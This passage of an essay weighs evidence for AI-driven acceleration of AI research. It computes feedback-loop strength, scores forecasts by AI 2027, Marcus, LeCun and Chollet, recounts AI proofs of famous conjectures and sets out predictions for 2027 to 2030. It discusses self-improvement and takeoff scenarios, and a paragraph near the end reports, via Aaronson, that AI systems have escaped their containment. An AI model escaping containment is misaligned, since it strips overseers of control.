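The sum is finite only when s, the strength of the loop, is below 1, the point at which the loop sustains itself. A steady pace of 1.4 times the old one corresponds to a strength of 0.29, and 1.9 times to 0.47. Even 2.9 times requires a strength of only 0.66. The 0.47 is close to the 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation with a fourfold gain in productivity. A tenfold gain over the same 16 index points would raise their figure to about 0.93. But Anthropic's best internal models have probably risen by more than 16 points over that period, and the loop is weaker if the same gain is spread over more points.

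These calculations assume the pace has settled, and nobody knows whether it has. A loop just past the threshold would also reach twice the old pace before speeding up further. The strength of the loop can also change, because a better model may help with parts of the research that the previous one could not do.

Cotra takes seriously the possibility that AI's speedups to research will compound. If today's researchers are ten times as fast and the next models make them faster still, she writes, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on the next model speeding up research at least as much as the last one did, and slower parts of the work could also hold the research back. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers told METR about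 "signs of life".

One year of data isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. METR's interval is too wide to reliably tell a steady rate of 1.9 from one that rose from 1.5 to 2.3. A second year would be more informative if chips and staff kept growing as they do now. If Anthropic's models improved at about the same doubled rate until October 2027, that would suggest a loop still below the threshold. If they improved four or five times as fast as before 2025, and kept accelerating with each model, it would be hard to argue that the loop was below the threshold.

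## How the predictions have fared

The dates given in many older forecasts have already passed, and another year of data from Anthropic will test today's forecasts. People who predicted superhuman AI often expected it far too early, though their recent forecasts about coding and research have been more accurate. Critics of language models were right that pretraining alone would not be enough, but the models soon learned to do several things the critics had said they couldn't.

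### Forecasts of an explosion

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (quoted by Marcus). At the end of 2025, the best models still could not do most ordinary jobs unsupervised.

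*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is easier to score because it follows a fictional company almost month by month. In the story, AI speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026. Later versions of the same system double the normal pace, and their successor triples it in January 2027. By March AI writes code better than any person, and by the end of the year it is superintelligent. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but his median date was later.

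At first, progress was slower than the scenario predicted. It expected coding agents to score 85% on a standard test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best scored about 75%. In February 2026, its authors reviewed their predictions for 2025 and found that the measures they could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

AI progress has since caught up with the scenario. METR concluded that Anthropic's overall pace of progress had doubled by October 2026. If so, Ajeya Cotra's reasoning implies that its algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before. In the scenario, algorithmic progress reaches twice its earlier speed at about that time and three times three months later, so the low end of Cotra's range is on schedule and the high end is slightly early. Mowshowitz puts events several months ahead of the scenario, but the low end of METR's range, a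 pace only 1.3 times the old one, would put them behind. The scenario's most important milestones all fall in 2027.

In October 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says it met that deadline. The claim is plausible, since its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. But OpenAI defined the goal and judged the result itself, and it had not published a pass mark beforehand. Its target of an automated researcher by March 2028 would be a better test if OpenAI published a pass mark for it now.

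Chan and colleagues made a forecast that is still open. They extrapolate that AI will have automated research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The length of task that AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Anthropic's best model could handle tasks of about twelve hours in the spring of 2026, which leaves roughly 27 months for further growth:

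| Doubling time | Task length by mid-2028 | In full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | about 6,100 hours | 3 years |
| 4 months | about 1,300 hours | 8 months |
| 7 months | about 170 hours | 1 month |

The forecast would therefore still hold after a modest slowdown, but not after a return to the old rate. The forecast also concerns tasks that a model completes only half the time, under test conditions. In OpenAI's real work, agents were reliable only on very short tasks, so a fair test in 2028 would be to count the real projects that agents had finished without help.

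Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has a shorter timeline, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The share of research and development that Anthropic's AI does almost alone rose from 1% to 26% in five months, and a straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in November 2027. There is no particular reason to expect a straight line, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest.

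### Forecasts by critics of language models

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". It argued that better word prediction isn't comprehension and that the scaling laws might not last. That argument has held up better than the title. Companies did later turn to other kinds of training, but the title was about all of deep learning, and the reasoning models that followed are also deep neural networks. The length of software task they could handle grew 180-fold from 2024 to 2026.

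In February 2025 Marcus wrote that AI companies were "making mild improvements", doubted that longer reasoning would help much outside mathematics and coding, and told investors to expect "a major correction, possibly soon". His description of the improvements as mild soon looked wrong. His doubt about longer reasoning has more support, since METR's researchers found no use for the tests that models designed for them in 2026. Marcus did describe a stock market correction in November 2026, 21 months later, but his forecast was hard to get wrong because it gave no date or size.

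He was more precise in May 2022, when he offered Musk a bet of $100,000 that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by 2029:

- explain what is happening in a film
- answer questions about a novel reliably
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

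Musk didn't take the bet. The proof task now looks close to being met, because in November 2026 a mathematician and Claude formalized an argument that would fill more than 250,000 pages. The kitchen task depends on robots, which have improved more slowly.

Yann LeCun gave his best-known example on a podcast in January 2022. He said no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered such questions correctly a little over a year later. People had discussed his example online by then, which may have helped, but models also handled many variations of it. LeCun was wrong about what text contains, but he may be right that text isn't enough to control a robot.

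In 2023 he gave a mathematical argument that language models were doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time. At 64,000 tokens, a length that NVIDIA's developers allowed in training, the chance would be less than one in a trillion trillion. Yet models solve hard problems at such lengths. The formula assumes that no mistake can be undone, but a model that has learned to check its work can notice a mistake and go back. Reinforcement learning rewards this because only the final answer has to be right.

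One of LeCun's forecasts is still open. In January 2025 he predicted that within three to five years, nobody sensible would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. That puts the deadline between January 2028 and January 2030. So far, AI companies have instead built more of their systems around language models.

François Chollet designed a test based on his doubts, the ARC puzzles, first published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a change to a grid of colored squares, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, and Chollet designed them so that memorized knowledge would help little. GPT-3 solved none. In June 2024, when GPT-4o solved about 5%, Chollet argued that larger language models would not do much better and that solving the puzzles would require searching through possible programs.

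Six months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance and suggested that o3 was searching through chains of reasoning much as he had proposed to search through programs. Results for pure pretraining fit his original claim. GPT-4.5, a far larger model than GPT-3 but without training in long reasoning, scored only about 10% in early 2025.

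ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, came out in March 2025. Pure language models initially scored zero on it, and reasoning models only a few percent. The best scores reached 54% that December and 85% in February 2026. A third version, released in March 2026, uses small games whose rules the player has to discover. Leading models scored below 1% at its release, but scores on the first two versions also started near zero, so the low scores are weak evidence of how long the third will remain difficult.

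### Forecasts of little acceleration

On September 27, 2026, Naam wrote that AI progress showed no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR reported a doubling at Anthropic. Naam had less information than METR, which could see models that Anthropic had not released.

Naam's estimate of the feedback loop also implies a forecast. If the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Once the pace has settled, a loop of that strength makes progress 11% to 25% faster. METR attributes most of a 90% gain to AI, though the low end of its range, a 30% gain, is not far above Naam's figures. The measurement is stronger evidence against his estimate than against his conclusion, because the pace can double without a self-sustaining loop.

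Ryan Greenblatt takes the possibility of an explosion very seriously, but his forecast for this year was too low, as were forecasts by people who reject the idea. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, although Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in a document published six weeks earlier.

It is too early to judge Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their rejection of a fast takeoff has held up so far, since doubling the pace of AI progress would fit two years of progress into one year, not into a month.

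### Whether the new proofs contain new ideas

Several critics claim that language models can't produce new ideas. The mathematics of 2026 is the best available test of this claim, because experts had tried the problems for decades and there were no answers to copy.

By May 2025, a group of mathematicians had tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the system slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have found any of the improvements within months.

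A year later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI's AI disproved an 80-year Erdős conjecture* (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training, prompting or harness for the problem. In September, another OpenAI model found a fatal flaw in the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* also reports rumors about where the proof came from, which OpenAI denied.

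The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,600 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498. Under the hypothesis, the difference between the estimate and the true number never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which for a million is 1,000.

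Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected one in the 2040s as of July, and still expected it in 2035 a week before it arrived. Many of them rarely update their answers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

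The proof is 17 million lines long and written for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers examined it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the exported proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

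Claude and Alpöge both contributed ideas. In a letter that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding case for the real problem. He credits Claude with one of the crucial steps after that and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends 41 days later, so one company's discovery quickly helped another. In August, an unreleased Claude model had attempted the hypothesis and failed, though Anthropic reported that it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. These accounts don't show how much of the later success came from Alpöge's guidance and how much from better models.

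Other results involved less human guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly better approximate answers are very hard to compute. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the proof the night it came out. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, quotes her as writing that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and suspected that a more natural proof exists.

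The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved in the same month. It concerned puzzles with n on-off switches and a list of rules, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, and according to the hypothesis, no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. On October 26, OpenAI announced a method that avoids it. A day later, Anthropic (2026) published its own method, discovered by an internal Claude model, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If it grew like the square root of n, for example, 10,000 switches would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

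People had to work hard to understand OpenAI's version. The company asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the checking, and he recruited the two computer scientists who had proposed the hypothesis. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that one of them, Russell Impagliazzo, found the first draft completely unreadable. The group wrote a clearer version before publication.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof amazing but says he has heard of no new technique or concept in it, and compares it to the brute force with which Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. He wrote this two days after the release, when almost nobody had had time to look for new concepts. Alpöge's account also describes something unlike brute force, though he works for Anthropic and had good reason to be enthusiastic.

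These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only repeat or rearrange what people have written. A code that a specialist doesn't recognize is a new idea by any ordinary standard, and if it counts as mere rearrangement, so does much of human mathematics. The results don't show that models can choose worthwhile questions, since people had posed all of these problems.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that a proof has to give people insight, so these are not proofs in the full sense. But experts can sometimes supply the insight afterwards. They have already explained an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Understanding also matters less for an intelligence explosion than for mathematics, because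 a better training method improves models whether or not anyone knows why it works.

Practical usefulness matters more, and the puzzle result has none so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. A self-improvement loop needs faster programs, and an AI system can therefore overturn a central belief about computation without providing them.

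### Why both sides claim to have been right

Supporters of the mainstream approach can cite sceptics' own past predictions about what would alarm them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI systems escaped their containment or solved famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he complains that people keep choosing a new sign to wait for. But these signs were supposed to show that AI had become powerful, and they don't show that its progress will keep accelerating.

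Critics can find support in how the successful systems work. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was wrong if he meant pretraining alone, as the results on ARC show. Besides pretraining, the systems that succeeded had reinforcement learning, long reasoning and often tools. In the Riemann case, Marcus emphasizes Lean, a symbolic program, and its library of over two million lines of mathematics, which people built over years. He also says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

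The critics were right if "the present approach" means enlarging a network that predicts text. But if it means pretraining followed by reinforcement learning, with the model running as an agent with tools, it has done much of what critics said language models could not do. The Erdős result counts especially against the view that symbolic tools deserve the credit, because the model had no special harness. Lean does improve reliability, though. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates but none that had them.

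Both sides have changed their positions. Fewer supporters now say that scale is enough, and critics who once doubted that neural networks could reason now stress that the networks reason best where a program can check the answer. It is fairer to judge people by their original predictions. Marcus was right that scaling would not be enough, but wrong that deep learning was hitting a wall. Chollet was right about the limits of pretraining but didn't foresee how soon a language model would learn to search.

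Marcus thinks the Riemann proof has limited importance because answers are easy to verify in mathematics and hard to verify elsewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws the opposite conclusion from the role of verification. He thinks the methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Only some AI research is easy to verify, since a program can score a small training run but not the choice of what to study.

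The mathematical results also show how quickly a bottleneck can disappear once answers are checkable. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the permanent, a basic calculation on tables of numbers, needs more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this as a problem that researchers had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous question in computer science. Two companies solved it on the same day with different bounds, so the ability isn't limited to one laboratory and doesn't depend on one gifted mathematician.

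### What each position predicts for 2027 to 2030

Few people in this debate have published forecasts on the same measures, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. Pace means the speed of AI progress compared with its speed from March 2024 to October 2025. Learning after deployment means that a system's parameters keep changing as it works. The share of research is the fraction that AI does with only high-level supervision.

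Progress at two or three times its old speed in 2027 would fit several positions, so the pace is more informative alongside AI's share of the research. If AI did nearly all the research and progress stayed at twice its old speed, that would favor the gradualists. If AI's share stopped rising at, say, 60% through several generations of models, that would favor the critics of language models.

| Measure | Present methods lead to an explosion | General intelligence needs a different approach | AI research has no single orthodoxy | AI improves itself without an explosion |
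|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Rises with each generation and reaches at least ten times the old pace | Slows as language models near their limits, then may jump if a new method works | No prediction about speed, but the leading method may change | Stays at a modest multiple of the old pace, perhaps one to three times |
| Learning after deployment | Saved notes and frequent retraining are enough, or automated researchers solve the problem | Language models still lack it, and a different kind of system achieves it first | Comes from a combination of methods | Improves slowly, and reliability lags behind ability |
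| Share of research done without people | Close to 100% by about 2028 | Levels off, because people still have to supply the decisive ideas | Varies widely between methods | High for well-specified tasks, while people still do the work between them |
| Success of rival methods | Small, or the leading companies absorb the useful parts | At least one clearly beats language models at something important; LeCun expects them to lose their central role by 2030 | Different methods lead in different fields | Possible, but with little effect on the overall pace |
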